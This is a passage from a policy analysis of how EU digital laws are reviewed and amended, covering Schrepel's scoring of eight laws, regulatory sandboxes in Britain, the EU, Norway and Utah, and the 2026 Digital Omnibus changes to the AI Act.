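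The enforcer does have one advantage: access to confidential data that no outsider could have compiled, such as the refusal rates on consent screens. It would be better to give an independent body the same access. The EU already has a Court of Auditors that examines the Commission's work, much as GAO examined the American law on sex trafficking without enforcing it. Congress did nothing with GAO's findings, so an independent evaluator would improve the reviews but not guarantee that lawmakers fix the law.

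### Schrepel's scoring of eight laws

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, examined how far the EU has equipped eight digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 for revision: the DSA, the DMA, the AI Act, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Chips Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and DORA, which covers the digital resilience of banks and insurers. He checked each law against 14 criteria in four groups, which follow the stages of a revision from noticing a problem to remembering what fixed it. The table combines his findings with the counts in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, his shorter account of the study.

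| Group | Criteria | Common | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duty to collect data on effects; real-time data; machine-readable reports | Some duty to collect data, in about three quarters of the laws | Real-time data (DSA only); machine-readable reports (two laws) |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; fixed review dates; duty or option to act | Reviews, typically every three to five years | Indicators that say what to measure (Chips Act and AI Act) |
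| Adaptation | Procedure; areas open to delegated and implementing acts; how much of the text can change; whether rules can be tightened, loosened or both | Quick changes to annexes and technical details | Changes to core definitions without a new law (none) |
| Institutional learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; consultation; impact assessment | Consultation, mostly advisory | A body with a mandate to propose changes (AI Act); anyone but the Commission able to start a revision (none) |

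The AI Act ranks highest on institutions, because it created an AI Office, a board of national representatives and an advisory forum, and the board can recommend amendments. Its review article also sets several review cycles. But under all eight laws, the Commission decides whether to begin a revision. Schrepel calls this a single point of failure, since a problem the Commission overlooks or prefers to ignore does not lead to a revision.

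The EU treaties give the Commission its monopoly on proposing laws, so the drafters of these eight laws could not have removed it. Parliament and the Council can still ask the Commission for a proposal, and under the DMA three member states can ask it to investigate whether the Act should cover new services or practices. The Commission must examine the request but may refuse it.

Some of the scoring is also too harsh. The DMA makes evaluation compulsory and leaves only a proposal to amend the law optional, but Schrepel writes that it calls for evaluation "where appropriate", which he takes to mean perhaps never. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from the list of high-risk systems if it no longer poses a significant risk, but he says the Commission can only add uses. The DSA's population rule is also a defined trigger, though a trivial one.

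A larger problem is that the criteria measure what a law provides, not what happens afterwards. The E-Commerce Directive would have done well on triggers. It required a review every two years, more often than most of the new laws do, and listed the questions to answer. The Commission delivered one report on time or nearly so, and then stopped reporting. The AI Act, which has the best institutions of the eight laws, was the first whose main duties lawmakers changed before those duties applied, and they did so years before its first full review was due. Schrepel does not test whether laws with more of these features were corrected sooner or better, and the laws are too young for such a test. His study shows which tools lawmakers have provided, but it remains a hypothesis that those tools improve laws.

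### His remedies, and the risk to legal certainty

Schrepel bases his four proposals on complexity science, the study of systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody can predict from the parts alone. He thinks digital markets are such systems, and that a law drafted to last unchanged will therefore fail. Broad wording can cover a new case within an old scheme, but it cannot help when the scheme itself stops making sense. This happened when ChatGPT did not fit a draft AI Act that sorted systems by purpose.

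Each law should state which parts are essential and leave the rest to faster procedures. Firms should send regulators data that computers can process, continuously where markets move fast. More people should be able to start a review. Schrepel suggests, for example, that member states with 35 per cent of the EU's population could demand one. Germany and France together have about 34 per cent, so they would need a third country such as Belgium. Reviews should also start automatically when an indicator, such as market concentration, passes a set level, and the reviewer should have to propose a change or explain why none is needed. Each law should have an expert body that records what worked, and a European board should check every three years whether the laws still fit together.

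The duty to propose or explain would do most to improve the two reviews, because the Commission could no longer just say it was too early. It would at least have to say what evidence would change its mind. Schrepel wants the expert body for the DMA to issue binding recommendations, but EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give such bodies.

Schrepel himself warns that easy revision can damage legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. A regulator that can change rules at will can also enforce them arbitrarily, and companies cannot plan if their duties keep shifting. He proposes fixing in advance when a review will happen, what will trigger it and how a change will be made, so that the process is predictable even if the rule is not. This is persuasive for technical details but less so for indicators that depend on the companies'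 own figures. For example, he suggests easing the burden on small firms once their compliance costs exceed a set share of revenue, which would give every small firm a reason to report high costs.

He also accepts that monitoring cannot reveal the companies and products that a rule prevented people from creating. He suggests surveying entrepreneurs about projects they abandoned and comparing countries with stricter and looser laws. He also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which can show what firms would do without a rule.

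## Regulatory sandboxes, from financial services to AI

The sandboxes that Schrepel recommends began in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and opened it in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that 57 countries had at least one by 2021. The FCA mainly wanted new products to reach customers faster. The EU also hopes that sandboxes will help authorities learn how its AI Act works in practice, and it requires every member state to have one.

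### How the British sandbox works

A start-up with an app for automated investment advice would normally need the FCA's authorisation before it could find out whether customers wanted the app. In the sandbox, it can first test the app on a limited number of real customers. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) describes the steps.

The firm applies with a proposal. It has to show that the product is new, that consumers would probably benefit, that it needs the sandbox to test the product, and that it has studied the relevant rules. If the FCA accepts the proposal, it assigns a case officer and then agrees a test plan with the firm. The plan covers the scale of the test, how to measure the outcome, what the firm must report and how it will protect customers.

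The legal relief depends on whether the firm already has a licence. A firm without one can get a restricted authorisation, which covers only the test. A licensed firm can get written guidance, a letter promising no enforcement action over the test, or a waiver of a particular rule. The FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law, which then covered much of finance. In the first year it used restricted authorisation most often, so the typical participant got a limited licence rather than an exemption from the rules.

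The FCA considered limiting tests to customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial. It feared that cautious people would opt out and distort the results, so it chose to agree safeguards case by case. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95 per cent of the value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it could not keep the promise. Firms that tested automated advice usually had a qualified adviser check it.

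Every firm also needs an exit plan to stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. When the test ends, the firm sends the FCA a final report, then decides whether to launch the product. A firm with a restricted authorisation must have the restrictions lifted before it can launch.

### What the evidence shows

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups of firms. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of the 50 had tested or were testing a product. About 90 per cent of the firms in the first group that finished a test were moving towards a wider launch. These figures show that firms used the sandbox, but the FCA was judging its own programme and had no comparison group.

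The FCA also learned that banks had refused accounts to several participants, especially those using digital currencies or similar technology. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the conditions for a licence, even for a small test. The FCA invited those that thought they could meet the conditions to talk to its staff before applying. It promised to use what it had learned in its policy work, but did not name any rule that it had changed as a result.

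*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) measured the sandbox's effect on fundraising. Firms entered the sandbox in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the paper compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. Entry raised a firm's chance of attracting money in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, against an average of 6.1 per cent. It also increased the amount raised by about 15 per cent over two years. A comparison with similar firms outside the sandbox gave almost the same estimate. Of the participants, 75 per cent survived, against 60 per cent of the similar firms.

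The main sample had only 56 firms, and the FCA had chosen them because it thought their products were innovative. A firm might also have waited to raise money until it entered the sandbox. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, who would have been the best comparison group. The 15 per cent figure needs particular caution because firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and a percentage increase from zero has no clear meaning. Cornelli and colleagues report that other ways of handling the zeros gave similar results.

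Hellmann and colleagues, at Oxford, paired each participating start-up with a similar one outside the sandbox. The participants did better than the outsiders, but no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA picked promising firms and did little to improve their prospects. But the fundraising comparison had only 38 pairs, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also found that after a start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered its industry and raised more money. Other firms may have copied what the FCA had accepted, or the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were already growing quickly.

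On this evidence, taking part in the sandbox probably helps a firm find investors, partly because the FCA has vetted it. Neither study tested whether customers were better off or whether the FCA wrote better rules.

### Can regulators learn from sandboxes?

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (*Georgetown Journal of International Law*, 2025) that there is little reason to expect sandboxes to produce better rules. Because firms choose whether to apply, a regulator learns nothing from the sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that insist the law does not apply to them.

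Allen also objects that an agency that has picked and coached a firm wants it to succeed, and may start to see the market as the firm does. She thinks this gives agencies a reason not to share what they learn with other regulators. When an international network of financial regulators tried to run joint tests across borders, only two of 38 applicants reached live testing. That was due more to the difficulty of meeting several countries' entry criteria at once than to secrecy.

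Allen also doubts that regulators need to relax rules in order to learn. She cites a 2019 report for the UN and the University of Cambridge, which found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox takes. An advice office that talks to start-ups might teach officials as much for less money.

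The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whose case for AI sandboxes Allen quotes at length, argues that legislators find it hard to overhaul a law as large as the AI Act, whereas officials can adjust a sandbox quickly. He also expects that regulators and firms who work together on a real product will find better rules than either would alone.

The disagreement is about whether a live test can reveal something that a conversation cannot. Sometimes it can. In one British test, customers of a savings product saved significantly more than a comparison group, which nobody could have established by interviewing the firm. The argument for live tests is stronger for AI, because developers often cannot predict how a system will treat people unlike those in its training data. But Ringe must also show that officials will act on what they see. Allen cites the law professor Doug Sarro, who studied Canadian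 sandboxes for crypto trading platforms and found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance, or after it had seriously harmed customers.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's sandboxes are for AI systems that are not yet on the market. The developer and a national authority agree on a sandbox plan, and the developer then builds, trains or tests the system under supervision for a limited time. The plan may include tests on real people. The authority advises on how to meet the Act's requirements and can stop a test that poses a serious risk that cannot be reduced.

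At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the participants did and learned. The main sandbox provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, requires inspectors and the bodies that certify AI products to take the report "positively into account" to speed up approval.

A developer that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. The same protection applies under other laws, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The developer must still compensate anyone the system harms.

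Each national authority must report to the Commission's AI Office and the Act's Board of national representatives every year, starting a year after its sandbox opens. The reports must cover incidents and lessons and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. Authorities must publish them online, in full or as abstracts, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance service.

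The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to set up their sandboxes. Ahern (2025) warned in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that they would struggle to build up staff, coordinate with each other and attract developers. The Commission also had to adopt common rules on admission, plans and exit reports (European Commission, *Article 58*). According to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission published a draft only in December 2025 and had not adopted it by April 2026. Countries therefore had to design their sandboxes without knowing the final rules.

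In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline for countries to open their sandboxes to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the old timetable, a country could have opened its sandbox on the day those rules took effect, leaving developers no time to prepare in it. The new timetable guarantees developers of these systems only four months to use a sandbox before the rules apply. A country that waits until the deadline will publish its first annual report in August 2028, eight months after the rules take effect.

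The amendments also allow, but do not require, the AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole EU. It would be open to AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and to systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Small and medium-sized firms would get priority, although few of them train such models or run such platforms. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

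### Spain and Norway

In August 2025, Ahern found only one AI Act sandbox in operation, Spain's. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced their plans. In April 2026, Marcelin still considered Spain the furthest ahead. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025, its AI authority, AESIA, drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act.

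Spain's sandbox therefore changed the advice that companies get, which helps developers who never took part, but there is no sign that it changed the law. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendments in November 2025, a month before the guidelines appeared. In the recitals of the final text, legislators justify the changes by citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, as well as consultations with the people affected, but do not mention results from any sandbox.

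Norway, which is outside the EU, has more experience with published results. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox for AI and privacy since 2020. Participants get guidance but no exemption from privacy law, and the authority publishes a report on each project. An early participant, the national welfare agency NAV, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave to help caseworkers decide whom to invite to a follow-up meeting. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV could lawfully use such a tool, but doubted that existing law allowed NAV to train it on past claimants' records.

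That finding was useful to lawmakers because it identified a legal doubt that the regulator could not resolve with advice. Only parliament or the government could resolve it, by providing a clearer legal basis. Other public agencies could also read the report and check whether they had the same problem. Datatilsynet found the problem without relaxing any rule, which supports Allen's claim that loosening regulation "is not a prerequisite for regulatory learning".

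### A hiring tool from entry to exit

Suppose a start-up has built a tool that ranks job applications, a use the AI Act classifies as high-risk. In September 2027 the start-up applies to its national sandbox, and the authority accepts it because the tool raises an open question about testing for ethnic bias.

The sandbox plan covers 400 people who apply for warehouse jobs with one employer and agree to take part. Recruiters read every application and decide without seeing the tool's ranking, so a bad ranking cannot stop anyone from getting a job. Afterwards, the start-up compares how the tool ranked applicants of different ethnic origins. The data protection authority helps supervise the sandbox because ethnic origin is sensitive data.

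The European Union's 2026 amendments allow a developer to use sensitive data to find bias, under strict conditions. The developer must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, protect the sensitive data, delete it once the bias is corrected, and give no "other parties" access to it. The start-up has no statistician and wants to hire an outside auditor, but the amendments do not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether an auditor under contract counts as one. The authority advises the start-up to have the auditor work in the start-up's office and see only totals.

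The tool would have shortlisted 90 of the 360 applicants from the ethnic majority (25 per cent) and 6 of the 40 from minorities (15 per cent). The gap may reflect bias, but one at least that large would appear by chance in about one test in six even if the tool treated both groups alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The exit report can include a warning about the tool, but it cannot establish whether the tool is biased.

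The start-up leaves the sandbox with its exit report in the spring of 2028. It gains less from the report than the maker of a medical device would, because the Act lets makers of hiring tools assess their own compliance. There is therefore no outside certifier whose work the report could speed up. The report would help mainly if an inspector later questioned the tool.

The authority has also learned that the rule on sensitive data may stop small firms from using outside auditors. The table shows how that finding could reach the people who can change the rule.

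| Step | Who receives it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exit report | The start-up and the national authority; the Commission and the Board only if the start-up agrees | Only if the start-up and the authority both agree |
| National authority's annual report | The AI Office and the Board | Yes, in full or as an abstract |
| Commission guidelines on the meaning of "other parties" | All developers and authorities | Yes |
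| Commission proposal to amend the Act | Parliament and the Council | Yes |

The Commission learns of the auditor problem if the authority describes it in the annual report, even if the start-up keeps its exit report private, but not if the authority writes only that it supervised a hiring tool successfully. The Commission, which alone can propose the amendment, must take the annual reports into account only "where appropriate".

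### Utah's negotiated relief

Utah passed an AI law in 2024 that created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it negotiate "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. Each agreement states which legal consequences the state will relax, for how long, for how many users and with what safeguards. For instance, it may give a company time to correct a violation before the state fines it. The first agreements last up to a year.

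In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The AI Act's sandboxes protect participants from fines, whereas this agreement lets a company do work that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Allen's objection to suspending protective rules is therefore stronger in Utah than in the EU. The trial can also produce evidence that a European sandbox could not, because it tests what happens when a professional no longer approves each decision.

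In Utah, lessons from trials reach the legislature more directly. The state's AI policy office must report to a legislative committee each year on what it has learned and recommend legislation. It chose mental health chatbots as its first subject, consulted therapists and companies, and made an agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what their operators can do with users' data.

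The law came only months after the ElizaChat agreement, too soon for a trial to have produced much data. Legislators probably learned more from the consultation, as Allen would predict. But the office had a subject, a deadline and a committee waiting for its recommendations, and these could have been useful even if no rules had been relaxed.

### What lawmakers would need from a sandbox

An authority that wants to improve the law has to choose participants by the legal questions they raise. If it takes the best applications, it will get firms that already expect to comply. The FCA's current programme for AI, AI Live Testing, has eight firms in its second group, including Barclays, UBS and part of Lloyds (FCA, 2026). Large banks have compliance departments and long experience with regulators, so their tests may reveal little about a small lender that has neither. The authority could instead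 publish a list of legal questions it cannot answer and look for firms that face them.

A regulator still could not force companies to join a sandbox. To check those that stay out, it would need inspections, complaints or tests like the flawed takedown notices Dara sent in India. Marcelin adds a risk specific to the EU, where developers may pick the country with the least demanding sandbox. The strictest authorities would then see the fewest hard cases.

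Even with well-chosen participants, small numbers limit what a sandbox can show. The 12 systems in Spain's sandbox cannot represent every high-risk use, and one hiring test with 40 minority applicants cannot establish bias. Several countries could combine their results if they measured the same things in the same way. The Commission's common rules on exit reports would be the natural place to require this.

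Publication is harder to arrange because it can put firms off. Under the AI Act, a developer can keep an unflattering exit report private, so the published ones will tend to show successes. In its draft rules, the European Commission wants authorities to share results for regulatory learning while keeping firms' information confidential. An authority could ask applicants, before admitting them, to agree to publication with trade secrets removed. Some would withdraw, but Norway has found participants on similar terms. The authority should also publish how many applicants it rejected and why, so that researchers can see how it chose.

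To limit capture, the official who helped a firm design its test should not also evaluate it. That requires more staff, and Ahern already expects national authorities to be understaffed.

None of this will change a law if nobody has to respond to the findings. The FCA has told the prime minister that it would avoid additional regulations for AI and rely on existing ones. It plans to publish an evaluation of its second group in early 2027. If the tests show that existing rules are unclear, the FCA can explain them better, but a finding that Britain needs a new rule would conflict with that commitment. In the EU, the Commission could commit to responding to every recommendation in the national reports by a set date and to explaining any rejection. In the hiring example, it would then have to say whether a start-up may let an outside auditor see the data.

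## The EU AI Act, amended before its main rules applied

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main requirements for hiring tools. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those requirements would have applied. It was the second large correction to the Act before its main rules applied. The first came in 2023, when legislators reworked the draft because it made no provision for models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

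### The models that the first draft missed

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems into four risk groups, which its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) still uses. The EU bans a few practices that violate fundamental rights, such as some forms of manipulation and surveillance. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Developers of some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Developers of the remaining systems have almost no new duties.

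A system's group depended largely on its intended purpose, the use its developer meant it for. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use in one of eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, or if it serves as a safety part in certain products, such as lifts and medical devices.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it could write a poem, debug code or rank job applicants, though OpenAI had not built it for any one of these tasks. Under the 2021 draft, a company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, including those on training data it had never seen. OpenAI, which had the data, would have had few duties beyond the disclosure required for chatbots.

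The European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models to its version of the Act in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, and negotiators settled the matter in December. The final Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a separate chapter that requires the developers to document their models, inform companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by whether training used more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks.

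Schrepel argues that this correction worked only because the Act was still a draft, and that an Act adopted before November 2022 would have locked in the wrong design. He is right that the Commission could not have made the change by delegated act. Delegated acts let it add high-risk uses only within the eight areas, not create a chapter of duties for a new group of companies.

The EU could still have passed an amending law. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. It was an easier change than adding rules on models, since most governments and members of Parliament wanted more time, whereas the rules on models nearly made the talks fail in 2023. But the duties on model developers did not apply until August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. If the Commission had proposed an amendment in 2023, it might have applied to those companies at about the same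 time.

The main advantage of a draft law is that Parliament and the member states can add rules to it without waiting for a Commission proposal. If the AI Act had already been adopted by early 2023, amending it to cover generative AI would have required the Commission to admit that its new law had missed such a widely discussed technology.

Schrepel also makes the correction sound more sudden and more complete than it was. Member states had been discussing general-purpose AI since November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, although their first idea was largely to exempt it. The 2024 chapter on general-purpose AI left the original scheme in place. The Act still classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, and a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model must meet the high-risk requirements, though it now has a right to information from the model's developer.

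### Why the high-risk rules depended on standards

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The maker of a hiring tool cannot tell from that word which tests to run or what error rate is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. European standards bodies write a standard and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, a firm may choose its own method, but it has to defend that method to an inspector who may read the Act differently.

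A missing standard causes a bigger problem for some products. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers do without an outside certifier if they follow harmonised standards. Under the text the EU adopted in 2026, when such a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer can use that option only if standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise it has to hire a certifier, and member states were also late in approving certifiers.

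In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the date and later said the work would run into 2026. Legislators mention the delay in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus but do not explain it. The timetable accounts for part of it. The bodies started before the Act's text was final and had only about nine months left once the EU published it. They also work by consensus among national delegations, which usually takes years, and had little experience turning a right such as non-discrimination into a technical test.

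The Commission and some member states were late too. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but the Commission reported in May 2026 that it was still preparing them. Member states were supposed to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, and some had not finished by May 2026. The Commission could also have written specifications itself to substitute for the late standards. The EU had made its main rules depend on the work of private standards bodies, the Commission and 27 governments, and had no way to make all of them finish on time.

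### From a floating start to fixed dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, linked the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of the missing tools. The rules would apply some months after the Commission decided that enough support was available, and no later than a set date.

| | Listed uses, such as hiring | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
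|---|---|---|
| AI Act of 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after its decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law of 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 February 2027, the rules would have applied to the hiring tool six months later, from 1 August. If it had waited until 1 July, the six months would have ended in 2028, after the latest start date, so the rules would have applied from that date instead.

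Parliament and the Council both replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. Parliament, which voted 569 to 45 in March 2026, wanted to provide "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies could not have budgeted for testing and staff around a decision that might come in any month. *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, says the floating start left businesses "in limbo".

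The mechanism was also weak because the Commission could have counted its own guidelines as sufficient support, even without any standards. The start of the rules would then have depended on the Commission's judgement of its own work, and companies that wanted more time would have had good reason to lobby it not to declare the tools ready.

Business groups disagreed about when the rules should start. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates and proposed the two dates that legislators adopted.

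The Commission's proposal already included those dates, as the latest possible ones. By fixing them, legislators gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed and ruled out an earlier start. The rules could still begin without standards, because under both versions those for hiring tools apply by 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Legislators told the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time" but set no consequence if it does not. Its guidance on how developers should monitor systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start.

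### What a postponement costs

Postponing a rule can change which products a law covers, as it did in the EU. Delay still looks like the mildest way to correct a rule, because nobody has to agree on a better text and companies that have not yet complied lose nothing. Colorado's legislature also postponed its AI Act before replacing it.

The AI Act does not apply its high-risk rules to a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its developer later changes the design significantly. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole model line. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet them from the first sale. By delaying the start date 16 months, legislators therefore also exempted systems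 launched during the delay. Of the exempted systems, only those meant for public authorities must later comply, by August 2030.

The exemption's effect depends on how often developers change their products. Many AI tools get frequent updates, and a large update would end the exemption. But the rule gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and then hold back improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

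The postponement also came so late that companies could not be sure the August deadline would move. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July. The process still went more smoothly than the one for the law on scanning private messages. The Commission had proposed the AI changes about 37 weeks before the deadline, compared with 15 weeks for the scanning law, and Parliament and the Council wanted nearly the same changes.

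### What legislators loosened, tightened and refused

The Digital Omnibus changed much more than dates. The table shows the main changes of substance.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Commission and member states encourage it; no duty on companies | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
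| Small mid-cap firms, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business | Same rules as large firms | Simpler paperwork and gentler penalties | As proposed, with some changes |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Machinery law applies, and must contain equivalent AI requirements by August 2028 |
| Systems whose developers decide that they are not high-risk | Developers register them, with reasons | No registration | Developers register them, without the summary of reasons |
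| AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |

The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save businesses up to 429.5 million euros a year, Niestadt reports, and more than half of that, 222.75 million, came from lifting the AI literacy duty. The real saving will be smaller because companies kept a weaker duty. The duty was also one of the few rules in the package that had already applied, since February 2025, so companies could report their experience of it. The Commission cited the burden on smaller firms but gave no figures on whether employees had learned anything.

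A large company that breaks the Act's high-risk rules faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the maximum is now the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of 100 million euros faces a fine of up to 3 million euros instead of 15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to breaches of the Act's bans.

For machinery, the effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. It must add AI requirements to the machinery law by delegated act, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. A factory robot's safety system could therefore be subject to nearly the same duties as under the AI Act, or to weaker ones if the Commission drafts the requirements loosely. For products such as medical devices, the Commission must also specify by August 2027 which duties it can relax because other laws already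 provide equal protection.

Legislators refused to end the registration of AI systems that developers themselves exempt from the high-risk rules. A developer whose tool has a use on the Act's high-risk list may conclude that the tool is not high-risk, for example because it only sorts job applications into folders by date. The developer must then record its reasoning and enter the tool in a public EU database. The Commission called registration a disproportionate burden for systems that posed no significant risk. Civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities objected, because the developer itself decides that the risk is low. Without an entry in the database, a regulator or a rejected applicant might never learn that the developer had exempted the tool.

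Parliament and the Council both restored the database entry but shortened it. The public will be able to see that a developer has claimed an exemption and which legal condition it relied on, but the form no longer includes a summary of the developer's grounds. A regulator can still ask for the full assessment but a rejected applicant cannot, so the database now helps people find doubtful claims more than judge them.

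The new ban is the clearest tightening of the Act. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A developer breaks the ban by selling a tool made to produce such material, or one that can easily and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. India has instead addressed this harm by giving platforms two hours to remove the images.

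That wording avoids the mistake of 2021. A ban on tools intended for such images would have covered specialised "nudifier" apps but not a general chatbot that makes them on request. The Act covers only professional use, so the ban does not apply to private individuals who use these tools for themselves, though they remain subject to criminal law.

### Article 112 and where the ban came from

The AI Act includes a schedule of reviews. Under *Article 112*, the European Commission must assess once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need to change. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on broader questions, such as whether to add a new area of high-risk use or improve supervision. It must also report on the entire Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary".

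The timing suggests that the annual review did not produce the new ban, although legislators cite the review when they introduce the ban in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus. The Commission sent its first annual report to the Council on 20 May 2026, 13 days after negotiators had agreed on the ban.

The report relied on older evidence. In May 2025, the Commission asked member states about the banned practices, and most saw no need for changes because the bans had applied for only three months. It consulted the public that summer and received 547 responses, of which just over 10 per cent proposed new bans. Its staff also reviewed 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025, and looked more closely at about 30 per cent of them. They found sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors, and concluded that the existing bans did not cover the tools that made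 them.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban, so this work probably did not drive it. Around the new year, users of X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of real women and of children. The Council added a ban in March 2026, and Parliament proposed its own. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes the ban as a response to the Grok scandal.

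The review could have mattered if the Commission had published it sooner. The incident data ended in May 2025 and the consultation in July, so the Commission could have reported the gap that autumn, before the scandal. It acknowledges limits to its method, including that the database draws mostly on media coverage. A review based on news stories will tend to find harms the press has already reported, though it can still show that a scandal is part of a pattern.

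The annual review did not lead to the postponement either, since it covers only the two lists. The postponement will weaken the reviews, because legislators moved the start of the high-risk rules but not the dates in Article 112. The report due in August 2028 would originally have followed two years of applying the rules to hiring tools and other listed uses. It will now follow only eight months, and the rules for AI in products will start on the day the report is due. Until December 2027, the annual reviews of the high-risk list will take place without evidence of how the rules work in practice.

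### Learning from implementation, or deregulation

The two members who steered the amendments through Parliament described them differently. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the conservative Arba Kokalari tells entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The liberal Michael McNamara says the amendments were about "establishing legal certainty" while keeping the Act's structure. Parliament passed them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March.

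McNamara's description fits the dates fairly well. The standards, certifiers and authorities were not in place, so companies would have had to pay for compliance without knowing what it involved. The amendment left the requirements themselves almost unchanged. Officials learned of the problem from preparations for the rules, which provided useful evidence about the timetable but not about whether the requirements protect anyone.

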